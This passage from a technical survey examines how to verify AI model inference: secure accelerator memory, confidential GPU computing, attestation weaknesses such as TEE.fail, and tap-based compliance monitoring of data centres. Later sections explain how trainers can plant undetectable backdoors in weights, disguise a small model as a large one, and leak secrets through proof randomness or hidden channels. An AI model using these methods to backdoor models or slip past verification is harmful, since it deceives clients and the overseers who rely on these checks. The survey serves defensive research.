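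Protecting the run increased the time for one classification by only 0.07%, from 1,160.93 to 1,161.76 milliseconds. Signing the result took another 230 milliseconds, or about 20% of the running time. Kiri and colleagues leave the signing time out of the overhead because any device that authenticates its results has to sign them. The isolation depends on 1,523 lines of code being free of errors, compared with 34,865 if the whole classifier ran in the chip's most trusted part.

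VECODI doesn't cover side channels, induced faults or invasive changes to the hardware. That is a serious gap for devices that often sit where anyone can reach them.

### Why encryption is not enough

An accelerator has too little memory on the chip for a large network, so it keeps weights and intermediate results in separate memory chips. Someone with access to the machine could read or change the data in those chips or on the wires connecting them to the accelerator. A secure accelerator therefore has to protect all data that leaves the chip.

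Encryption keeps the data secret. The chip uses a secret key to generate a pad, a random-looking string of bits, and flips each bit of the data where the pad has a 1. For example, if the data is 0101 and the pad is 0011, the chip stores 0110. Applying the same pad again gives back 0101.

An attacker who can't read the weight can still change it. Flipping the first stored bit gives 1110, which the chip decrypts to 1101. In the usual notation for signed numbers, this changes the weight from 5 to −3, and the chip can't detect the change.

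To detect tampering, the chip stores an integrity code with each block of data. It computes the code from the block, the block's address and a secret key, so an attacker without the key can't produce a valid code for altered data. Including the address also lets the chip detect when a valid block has been moved.

But the attacker can still record a block together with its code and put both back later, which is called a replay attack. For example, someone could restore the intermediate results for an earlier photograph, and the chip would classify that photograph but name the new one in its report. To prevent this, the chip uses a version number that goes up each time it writes a block. It includes the number in the integrity code, so an old block fails the check. It also uses the number to generate the pad, because using one pad twice would reveal which bits had changed.

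The chip then needs a safe place for the version numbers. A 16 GB memory has about 268 million blocks of 64 bytes, and a 56-bit version number for each would take 1.9 GB, whereas Google's first TPU had 24 MB of memory on the chip. Processors therefore store the version numbers off the chip as well and protect them with a tree of integrity codes, keeping only the root on the chip. If each node of the tree covers 64 entries, the chip may have to fetch four nodes to check a single block.

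This is why the original Intel SGX protected only 128 MB, the limit Slalom had to work within. Shrivastava and Sarangi note in *Securator* that Intel's later server version encrypts up to 512 GB but drops integrity and replay protection in hardware. That version keeps data secret, but it can't guarantee a correct result against someone who can alter the memory.

### One version number for a whole layer

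A general-purpose processor may write to any block at any time, so it needs a version number for each block. A neural network accelerator writes whole layers in an order that its designers know in advance, and it normally writes every block of a layer's output the same number of times. One version number can therefore cover the entire output.

GuardNN needs only a few counters on the chip. One counts inputs, and another counts the layers whose results the chip has written for the current input. If the chip writes once per layer, all the results of layer 2 for the third photograph get the version (3, 2). When the chip reads them back, the ordinary processor supplies the expected version, and the integrity check fails if that version is wrong. Weights don't change while a network is in use, so their version can stay constant.

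*TNPU*, by Lee, Kim and colleagues, describes a similar method for phone chips, in which the accelerator and the main processor share one memory. Protected software on the main processor keeps one version number for each table of values. When a table is too large for the accelerator to process at once, the accelerator works on it in pieces, and each piece has its own number until all the pieces reach the same version. The list of numbers took up 1.3 KB on average, so a small conventional tree can protect it without much delay.

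Both designs still store many integrity codes outside the chip. TNPU has an 8-byte code for every 64-byte block, which by itself adds 12.5% to the memory traffic. Securator instead keeps one code for each layer. It combines the codes of all the blocks the chip writes using XOR, a bitwise operation whose result doesn't depend on order. It does the same for the blocks the chip reads back, and the two results must match.

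Securator also uses a small on-chip circuit to generate the version numbers. Suppose a layer has two input channels and the chip produces three pieces of output. The chip writes all three pieces after the first channel and updates them after the second, so the version numbers run 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2. The pattern then repeats for the next part of the image. Three numbers describe the whole sequence: how many times in a row each version occurs, the highest version, and how many times the pattern repeats.

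Adding up codes in any order has the same weakness as the fixed checksums for matrix products. *SeDA* (Xuan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which someone swaps blocks within a layer without changing the total. Including each block's position in its code prevents this. Securator's published formula already includes the position, so it should resist the attack.

SeDA also chooses its block sizes so that the pieces one layer writes line up with the pieces the next layer reads. Otherwise the chip would have to fetch and check some data twice. To save chip area, SeDA uses one encryption engine to make several pads by combining a single pad with different fixed keys. This looks risky for secrecy because the pads for the first and second parts of a block differ by the same bits in every block, so someone who learned the contents of one block could learn something about all the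 others.

With a single code per layer, the chip may also process an entire layer of altered data before it finds the mismatch, so it must hold back its output until the last check has passed.

### How much the protection slows a chip

| Design | How its designers tested it | Slower than an unprotected accelerator by | Conventional protection with a tree, same test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardNN, encryption only | FPGA, against the open-source accelerator CHaiDNN | 0.2% to 3.1% | not tested |
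| GuardNN with integrity | simulated server chip | about 1% or 5% | 25% |
| TNPU | two simulated phone chips | 9.0% and 8.6% | 21.1% and 17.3% |
| Securator | simulated phone chip | roughly 5% to 12% | 45% |
| SeDA | simulated server and phone chips | under 1% | 22.0% and 21.1% |

GuardNN's best-known overhead figure, about 3%, is for secrecy alone. The FPGA prototype had no integrity codes, and its FPGA couldn't attest its own configuration, so a client would have had no proof that a result was correct. Hua and colleagues only simulated the version with integrity. They give its average slowdown for inference as 1.05% in the text but report 5% for the image classifier VGG, so the average may be a misprint for 1.05 times the original running time.

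The rows of the table are not comparable. Shrivastava and Sarangi simulated two of the rival designs and found TNPU 27% slower than an unprotected accelerator, three times the slowdown its designers reported. They found GuardNN 64% slower in one comparison and 75% slower in another, but they gave it 64-byte blocks instead of the 512-byte blocks its designers recommend, on the grounds that large blocks force the next layer to read data in an inconvenient order. They report that Securator was 20.56% faster than TNPU. The table gives a range for Securator because this figure can be combined with TNPU's 27% slowdown in more than one way.

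The comparison with conventional protection is more reliable. In four separate simulations, exploiting the network's regularity removed more than half of the slowdown, and in SeDA's nearly all of it. *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (Xuan, Xuan and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by largely the same team, also simulated energy use. Its method raised memory-access energy by less than 1.6%, compared with about 30% for the tree.

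Protecting outside memory doesn't protect data inside the chip, which the accelerator has to decrypt before using. This matters when several programs share an accelerator. *sNPU*, by Feng, Feng and colleagues, cites LeftoverLocals, a flaw in chips from Apple, AMD and Qualcomm that let one program read another's data in the accelerator's local memory. According to the paper, current phones avoid such problems by switching the whole accelerator between protected and unprotected use, which reduces its performance by 10% to 20%. The paper's FPGA prototype separates the programs with almost no loss of speed and less than 1% extra hardware.

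### Confidential computing on NVIDIA GPUs

Cloud customers can already buy a form of this protection, called confidential computing. Intel's TDX shields the customer's virtual machine on the processor, and NVIDIA's H100 and newer B200 extend the shielding to the GPU. The client gets one report from the processor and another from the GPU, and the GPU releases the keys for its encrypted connections only after both reports pass the check.

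The B200 encrypts data and commands sent between the CPU and the GPU, as well as traffic between GPUs, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026). The paper doesn't list the GPU's own memory as encrypted. That memory sits in the same package as the GPU, so it would be harder for an attacker to reach than the separate memory chips in GuardNN's design, but the client still has to rely on the package to protect it instead of on encryption and integrity codes.

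| Hardware | Workload | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|
| One B200, standard software settings | text generation | 35% to 39% |
| One B200, tuned software | text generation | under 1% |
| Four B200s, tuned | model with 229 billion weights | about 1.5% |
| Eight B200s, tuned | the same model | about 3% |
| Eight B200s | training | 10% to 13% |
| One H100 | Mistral, 7 billion weights | 15% |
| One H100 | Qwen3, 30 billion weights | 17.5% |

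The difference between the first two rows comes mainly from how the software submits work to the GPU. Protection hardly slows the GPU's arithmetic, but it adds about 12 microseconds to each job the processor submits, because the command has to travel over an encrypted channel. Asad and Grunseid wrote a test program that imitates one step of text generation with 181 such jobs. Protection increased its time from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. When the program recorded the whole step in advance and submitted it as one job, the time rose only from 2.50 to 2.59 milliseconds.

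The H100 figures come from *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026). They report gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% relative to the slower, confidential run, but their token counts give 15% and 17.5% relative to the normal run. The wait for the first token grew by 21.8% and 27.8%. Wang and colleagues didn't look for the cause, so some of this loss may also be avoidable with better settings.

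Neither study tested whether the protection works. Asad and Grunseid assumed it does, and they work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in low figures. Wang and colleagues ran their tests without Secure Boot, which checks the software that starts the machine.

Even the worst of these losses is tiny compared with the work of generating a proof. A service that needs 100 GPUs would need about three more at an overhead of 3%, but about 7,200 more to prove every reply with FlashProve at its published ratio of 72.

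### Anthropic's design for confidential inference

Attestation can also control who gets a decryption key. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, which accompanies a report written with the security company Pattern Labs, describes a design that keeps prompts and model weights encrypted until a server needs to process them. Most of the inference software stays outside the protected part because it is large and changes often. A small program called a loader runs in a separate virtual machine, decrypts the data, passes it to the accelerator and encrypts the results.

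A security chip called a trusted platform module measures each stage of the loader's startup. A key server compares the result with the approved value and releases the decryption keys only if the two match. The loader accepts only programs signed by Anthropic's build system, which requires that several engineers have reviewed the code.

The design is meant for secrecy and would need additions before it could settle a dispute about model substitution. In the basic version, Anthropic's own key server, not the client, checks the report. The loader's measurement also stays the same whichever approved program the loader runs, so it doesn't show by itself which model produced a reply. Anthropic is considering letting other parties validate the code and run their own key servers, which would make the evidence more useful to outsiders.

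Anthropic describes this as early research. It says methods for sharing encrypted memory between a processor and an accelerator are not yet well established, so for now it would rely on its computing providers for physical security.

### Attacks that expose the keys

Physical security has proved to be a weakness. In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech disclosed TEE.fail, a physical attack that extracted secret keys from Intel's and AMD's TEEs, including in some cases the attestation keys of fully updated machines. SecurityWeek reported that attackers can also use such keys to undermine the attestation of NVIDIA's GPUs and run AI workloads without any protection.

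The attacker needs physical access to the server and, according to *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025), control of the operating system's kernel. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside the laboratory.

Neither Intel nor AMD promised a fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's earlier position that physical attacks of this type are outside the scope of its products' protections. AMD took the same view and planned no firmware update. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a later post on an Ethereum research forum, adds that Intel can't repair the memory encryption in existing processors with a software update. It also describes a forged report with nonsensical measurements that passed as genuine at Intel's highest level of trust.

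How much this matters depends on whom the client suspects. A model provider that rents servers from a large cloud company usually can't touch them, so it would need the company's help to carry out such an attack. The company has guards, other customers and little to gain from one provider's fraud. But a provider that owns its data centre has physical access and can control the operating system, so a client who suspects it is worried about the very attacker that the makers exclude.

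### Attestation or proof?

Attestation has large practical advantages for a client who mainly wants to rule out model substitution. It works with the floating-point model the provider already serves, including random sampling and conversations of any length. Nobody has to build an integer version of the model or make the server's arithmetic reproducible, because attestation shows which code ran and doesn't rely on recalculating the answer. The weights can also stay secret.

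The main disadvantage is that attestation doesn't check the arithmetic. One of the faulty GPUs in ByteDance's clusters could return a wrong number and still sign a valid report. Integrity codes would catch a bit that Rowhammer flipped in outside memory, but they can't catch an error in the circuits that multiply and add.

A hardware Trojan defeats attestation in the same way. Suppose someone built the weight-swapping Trojan of Warnecke and colleagues into an accelerator like GuardNN. The chip would hash the correct weights as they arrived, compute with the altered ones and sign the result. Attestation therefore does little for a designer who distrusts the foundry, because the foundry makes the chip that signs the reports. Hua and colleagues state that GuardNN needs a trusted manufacturer.

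Anyone with a leaked key can sign any number of false reports, even for results from an unprotected machine, until the maker finds out and revokes the certificate. A sound proof, by contrast, doesn't depend on any secret inside the prover. Attestation has no number comparable to a proof's soundness error, because the chance that someone has stolen a key depends on physical security and people's motives.

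A provider could attest every reply and prove a few at random. Proving one reply in a thousand with FlashProve would add about 7% to the GPU time, as long as the provider served the integer version that the proof covers. These checks would soon expose a provider that used a stolen key to substitute a smaller model on every reply, but they would probably miss one that altered a single reply.

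## What remains unproved when a proof is valid

If a provider proved every reply, it could not alter any of them without being caught. But each proof would still show only that y = F(W, x), and a client can be harmed even when that is true. The weights may contain a backdoor or belong to the wrong model. The chip may leak what it computes, and the machines beside it may be doing undeclared work.

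### A backdoor in the committed weights

Warnecke and colleagues' Trojan swaps weights inside the chip, so a proof would expose it. Someone who trains the model can instead put a backdoor into the weights W before anyone commits to them. The backdoored answer is then the correct output of the committed model, so its proof is valid.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it change a few of the least significant digits in any application so that the classifier approves it. The company could sell this service to applicants.

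One of their methods works on any classifier. The trainer adds a part to the network that reads some digits of the input as a digital signature and changes the answer if the signature is valid. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the altered classifier and the original disagree, so the bank can't discover the backdoor by testing. The trainer can also make the backdoor survive further training. But *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) points out that someone who can read the weights can easily find the signature check.

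Another method hides the backdoor even from people who have all the weights and the training data. Some training methods start by drawing random numbers that become part of the network. The malicious trainer replaces them with numbers that look random but contain a hidden pattern, then follows the agreed procedure exactly. Finding the pattern would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. A proof that the trainer carried out every step correctly would therefore still be valid, unless it also covered the source of the random numbers.

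This method was limited to networks with one hidden layer. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends it to deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input. The backdoor is a secret list of numbers that the trainer can add to any input with almost no effect on the output. An attacker could use it to make a system treat two very different inputs as nearly the same. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can efficiently find such a pair.

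Even unlimited computing power hardly helps to detect this backdoor. If the first layer compresses n numbers into m, a test's chance of reporting a backdoor differs by at most about √(m/n) between clean and backdoored networks, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For 10,000 numbers compressed into 100, this bound is roughly 0.1.

These theorems don't cover today's large language models, which don't begin with a frozen random layer. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that one existing method can hide a backdoor in any network, including a language model, but it relies on a form of cryptography that is still impractical. So nobody has shown a practical, provably undetectable backdoor in the kind of model whose computation FlashProve or *Sable* can prove, though there is also no known test that rules one out.

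Goldwasser and colleagues discuss two remedies that don't require finding the backdoor. One is to prove that the training was done correctly, using random numbers that the trainer didn't choose. The client can supply them, or several parties can generate them together. Proving the training takes far more computation than the training itself, and is not yet feasible for a large language model. The proof also helps only if the client specified the procedure, because a trainer who is free to choose the data can plant a backdoor in it.

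The other remedy is to add random noise to each input before it reaches the model. This requires little extra computation, but the client has to know roughly how large the attacker's changes are. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can make larger changes, and enough noise to disrupt those may make the model useless on ordinary inputs.

### Whose weights were they?

A commitment shows that a provider used the same weights each time, but not where they came from. If the weights are public, an auditor can recompute the commitment from them, as long as the provider discloses any random numbers it mixed in. If they are secret, someone who has examined the model has to confirm that the commitment matches it.

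An outside evaluator could provide this link without seeing the weights. The evaluator would request proofs of the model's answers during the tests and publish the commitment with the scores. Clients could then check that their own proofs use the same commitment. At FlashProve's speed, one H100 would take about two and a half hours to prove the answers to 1,000 multiple-choice questions of up to 1,024 tokens each. The commitment should also cover hidden instructions, as it does in FlashProve-Next, because they can change a model's behaviour as much as changing the weights can.

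There is demand for this kind of evidence. In May 2026, FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety held a workshop for more than 100 researchers and engineers on verifying AI development. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), proving which version of a model is running appeared feasible with current methods and commercially useful.

Without such a link, a provider can commit to weights that fall short of the model's advertised description. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) shows that a provider can fill a large declared architecture with weights that make it behave exactly like a much smaller model. The provider can then run the small model and prove that its answers are outputs of the large one. These proofs are sound because the committed weights do give those answers, but they don't show that the provider ran a large model.

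In the team's test, a 6-layer model passed as one with 12 layers of twice the width. Disguising it did not slow it down, while a genuine model of the declared size took 2.4 times as long to read a prompt and 3.1 times as long to generate text. Producing a proof took about the same time for the disguised model as for the genuine one, so the provider saves much less if it has to prove every reply than if clients audit only a few.

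Requiring a proof that the weights aren't trivial would add a lot of work for every matrix, and Gong and colleagues expect that an attacker could find other weights that pass. They suggest surprise tests with difficult prompts, which can make the fraud riskier but can't rule it out. The reviewers who accepted the paper also questioned the motive, since many customers judge a model by its answers rather than its size. That seems right for most clients. If an evaluator has tested the committed model and it scored well, its size matters mainly to clients who are paying for a larger model.

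### Where and when the computation took place

A proof shows that a valid computation exists. Song says the claim behind FlashProve-Next is about possessing a valid record, "not about which GPU executed what". A provider could send a client's prompt to a machine in another country, return the answer, and produce the proof on its own servers a week later.

A valid proof doesn't show which chip ran the model or where that chip is. A provider can't use this gap to save money on a reply it has to prove, because creating a valid record afterwards takes at least as much computation as running the model honestly. But the gap matters to a hospital that must keep patient data in one country, or to a government that wants to know which chips did the work. Attestation can identify the chip, and it slows well-tuned servers by a few percent, but the client has to trust the chip's maker. The client would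 also need evidence of the chip's location.

A valid proof does not establish when the computation ran, so a provider could return a stored reply with its old proof. To prevent this, the client in FlashProve-Next includes a new random number in each request, and the proof must cover that number. This adds almost no overhead.

### A correct chip that leaks or stops

A chip can return the right y with a valid proof and still pass secrets to an outsider through radio signals, power consumption or the timing of its messages. It could even use the proof itself, because a zero-knowledge prover picks random numbers to hide the weights. A malicious chip could pick numbers that encode a few of those weights for someone who knows the code, and the verifier would still accept the proof.

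Deliberate failures can also carry information, a danger Zebra's designers had already described. MIRI's proposal for verifying AI computation, a working draft by Naci Cankaya, therefore requires the two sides to agree in advance on how many failures they will tolerate before investigating.

The owner can block hidden signals in messages by passing all traffic through a trusted relay, which converts the light in a fibre to an electrical signal and back, and sends the messages on at regular or random times. Shielding and deliberate radio noise reduce other leaks. According to the proposal, holding hidden channels below kilobits per second is much more realistic than eliminating them. At one kilobit per second, copying a model with 100 billion 8-bit weights would take 25 years, which is probably slow enough, but a 256-bit encryption key would leak in about a quarter of a second.

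A Trojan can also switch the chip off on a certain date. The remedy is a spare chip from an unrelated supplier, which may double the hardware cost. Proofs can also fail to arrive, and Song writes that on-time delivery "is not a theorem". If a provider makes four independent attempts at a proof and each has a 1 in 32 chance of failing, all four fail about once in a million. But nobody has measured the failure rate for a real service, and attempts on chips with the same Trojan are not independent.

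### Work that nobody declared

Suppose a data centre has 10,000 GPUs, uses 6,000 of them to answer customers, and proves every answer. The other 4,000 could be training a prohibited model, and every proof would still be valid. This would matter a great deal to governments that had agreed to limit AI development, though most customers would have no reason to care.

A data centre's owner might also prove work that it never did on the machines in question. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, point out that a trainer who supplies all the commitments can make up a consistent set for "phantom computations". An inspector therefore needs some evidence from a source other than the owner.

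In MIRI's proposal, this evidence comes from the cables. The proposal is meant for an agreement between rival states, such as the United States and China, each of which would assume the other has tampered with any chip it supplies. The states might agree, for instance, to run only approved AI models and ban certain uses of them. The hardest violation to catch would be an approved model put to a banned use. The prover is the state that owns the data centre, together with its companies, and the verifier is the other state.

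1. Guards and sensors secure a group of perhaps a few hundred AI chips, so that data can enter and leave only through monitored cables.
2. A network tap, which is a simple device with no software, receives a copy of everything on those cables. It hashes the data and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The prover gets a copy of what the tap sends, recomputes the hashes, and so confirms that the tap reveals nothing else.
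3. The prover keeps the original data, or keeps enough information to reproduce them.
4. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random. The prover has to deliver the matching data to an isolated set of computers inside the data centre.
5. At least three computer systems, trusted respectively by the prover, the verifier and a third party, check the data against the hashes, rerun the computation and look for violations. A result leaves the room only if they all agree.

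Neither side has to trust the other's chips. The only parts that both sides must trust are ones without logic, such as optical splitters, in which two glass fibres are fused so that light from one enters both. Inspectors can examine these under a microscope.

The fast chips rerun the model on the inputs, and a small trusted device compares their output with the one the prover claimed. The chips don't receive the claimed output, so a tampered chip can't fake a match.

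The rerun must also reproduce the original output exactly. If small differences were normal, the prover could hide messages in them. Cankaya argues that servers can make their outputs reproducible at their usual speed if they avoid operations whose order depends on chance and record the details that affect rounding, such as the batch size at each step.

#### What random checks can establish

If 3,000 random checks find no violations, the verifier can be 95% confident that no more than 0.1% of the recorded work broke the rules. The number of checks needed doesn't depend on how much work there was, so checking remains practical for a very large data centre.

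But in the proposal's example, a fleet of 200,000 GPUs handles about 17 billion requests a day, and even 0.1% of that is 17 million requests. Random checks are therefore good at limiting large violations, such as a hidden training run, but poor at finding a few hundred dangerous requests.

The proposal relies on states wanting to keep their cheating secret. One failed check can expose a whole operation, so a state may decide that even a small risk of detection is too high. This deterrent gives no protection against a state prepared to break the agreement openly.

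#### The place of zero-knowledge proofs

Zero-knowledge proofs, the proposal's second choice, would replace the isolated computers. Those computers are a serious risk for the prover because they process its weights and its customers' data on hardware the other side controls. The taps and guards would still be needed, because a proof has to refer to data that an independent device recorded.

Slow proofs are still useful if the verifier checks only a sample of requests. At the speed of zkLLM, the 2024 system, 100 GPUs (0.05% of the example fleet) could prove about 11,000 requests a day. If every proof were valid, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of requests broke the rules. If zkLLM's measured trend continues, a model 100 times larger would need about ten times as many GPUs for the same result.

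The calculation leaves out the difference between integer and floating-point arithmetic. The tap records the output of the floating-point model, which won't always match the output proved for the integer version. The proposal lists proofs that reproduce the chip's exact rounding as an open problem. Both states could instead require integer models, which would make the proofs much easier but change the models that everyone runs.

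#### Limits and costs

The proposal's target cost is less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%, but nobody has built the whole system. Several parts need engineering work, including a tamper-resistant device that removes hidden signals from network traffic. Researchers also don't know what share of the traffic leaving a real AI data centre an inspector could reproduce.

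A mismatch may be hard to interpret because it could come from cheating, a software error or a bit flipped by a cosmic ray. False alarms will soon destroy the agreement if the verifier treats every mismatch as a violation, but accepting every excuse would let the other side cheat safely. The two sides need to agree on how to investigate mismatches before the first one occurs.

Taps on the outer cables also miss traffic between chips inside a group. This is acceptable when the chips are answering requests, but a large training run spreads over many groups, so inspectors would have to secure a much larger area or tap far faster cables. The system can't cover data centres that the verifier doesn't know about, so intelligence services and agencies that track chip sales would have to find them.

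To find hidden work inside a known data centre, the verifier could test whether the machines have spare memory. It would fill a machine's memory with random data and then request randomly chosen pieces under a deadline. A machine that had kept room for a secret program would have to fetch some pieces from elsewhere, and reading from another server takes one or two microseconds, compared with about 0.1 for local memory. Filling the main memory of a group of chips would take tens of minutes, and filling its solid-state drives would take hours. Nobody seems to have shown that a probe on the network can distinguish one server's memory from another's by timing the replies.

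Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose using taps to verify training. In their plan, the trainer commits to the data, architecture and starting weights, then publishes hashes of intermediate results throughout the run while taps record the traffic between machines. An auditor later picks random steps, and the trainer proves that they match both the hashes and the recorded traffic. The plan would check the chip's actual floating-point operations, but only at sampled positions.

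They estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training, or $2 million to $10 million for a $100 million run. Most of that would pay for making the arithmetic repeatable, and the estimate leaves out the work of producing the proofs. The team expects a proof of concept to take about 36 months. The plan doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or training across several data centres, which make up a large part of current practice, so the low figure is better seen as a target for the simplest case.

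### Checking the verifier's code

A proof's guarantees hold only if the verifier makes the right checks. One missing check can make every proof worthless, and people may not notice because proofs of correct computations still pass. zkLLM's public code had this kind of flaw, since it accepted proofs after Xia and colleagues altered the weights.

FlashProve's Lean proofs reduce this risk for its protocol, but *Sable* notes that FlashProve's developers only tested the C++ and GPU programs and did not prove them correct. An error in translating the protocol into those programs could therefore go undetected, as could a compiler fault or a virus on the client's laptop.

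Lean proofs also start from assumptions that Lean can't check, such as the security of a hash function. Song labels every claim about FlashProve-Next as proved, assumed, measured, estimated or open. Most of the soundness argument is written in Lean, but the newer, faster prover doesn't yet have a complete proof of zero knowledge.

One of the assumptions, a declared limit on rounding errors, was false. For large negative inputs, PyTorch computes a common activation function as exactly zero, although the true value is slightly below zero. In a real run, the error was five times the declared limit, so Song loosened the limit. The original limit would have caused honest work to be rejected. A limit that is too loose would let dishonest work pass, and honest test runs would never reveal the problem.

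The easiest safeguard is a second verifier written by different people. FlashProve-Next has one verifier in Rust and another in Python, and running both takes a client little extra time. Two programs can still share an error if both follow the same faulty specification, so someone also has to try to get false proofs accepted. Mathematically verifying the compiled program would give stronger evidence. This takes expert labour, but only once for each version.

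The verifier's random challenges also need a trustworthy source. FlashProve-Next takes 315 samples when a hash function picks them, because the prover can then retry in private. With a random number from an outside source, it takes only 153, which roughly halves the proving work. That mode also has a weaker guarantee, a risk of one in a million over about a billion attempts.

The auditor must be relied on to release the outside number at the right time. In the plan of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the auditor signs the end of the record and then reveals the number, which selects the samples. If the auditor leaked the number early, the trainer could cheat on everything outside those samples.

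To avoid relying on one person, several parties can each commit to a random number, then reveal the numbers and add them in a finite field. The sum is unpredictable as long as at least one party chose honestly and everyone reveals. This takes only a few short messages. But the last party to reveal can work out the sum first and stay silent if it doesn't like the result, so the rules have to treat a prover's silence as a failed audit.
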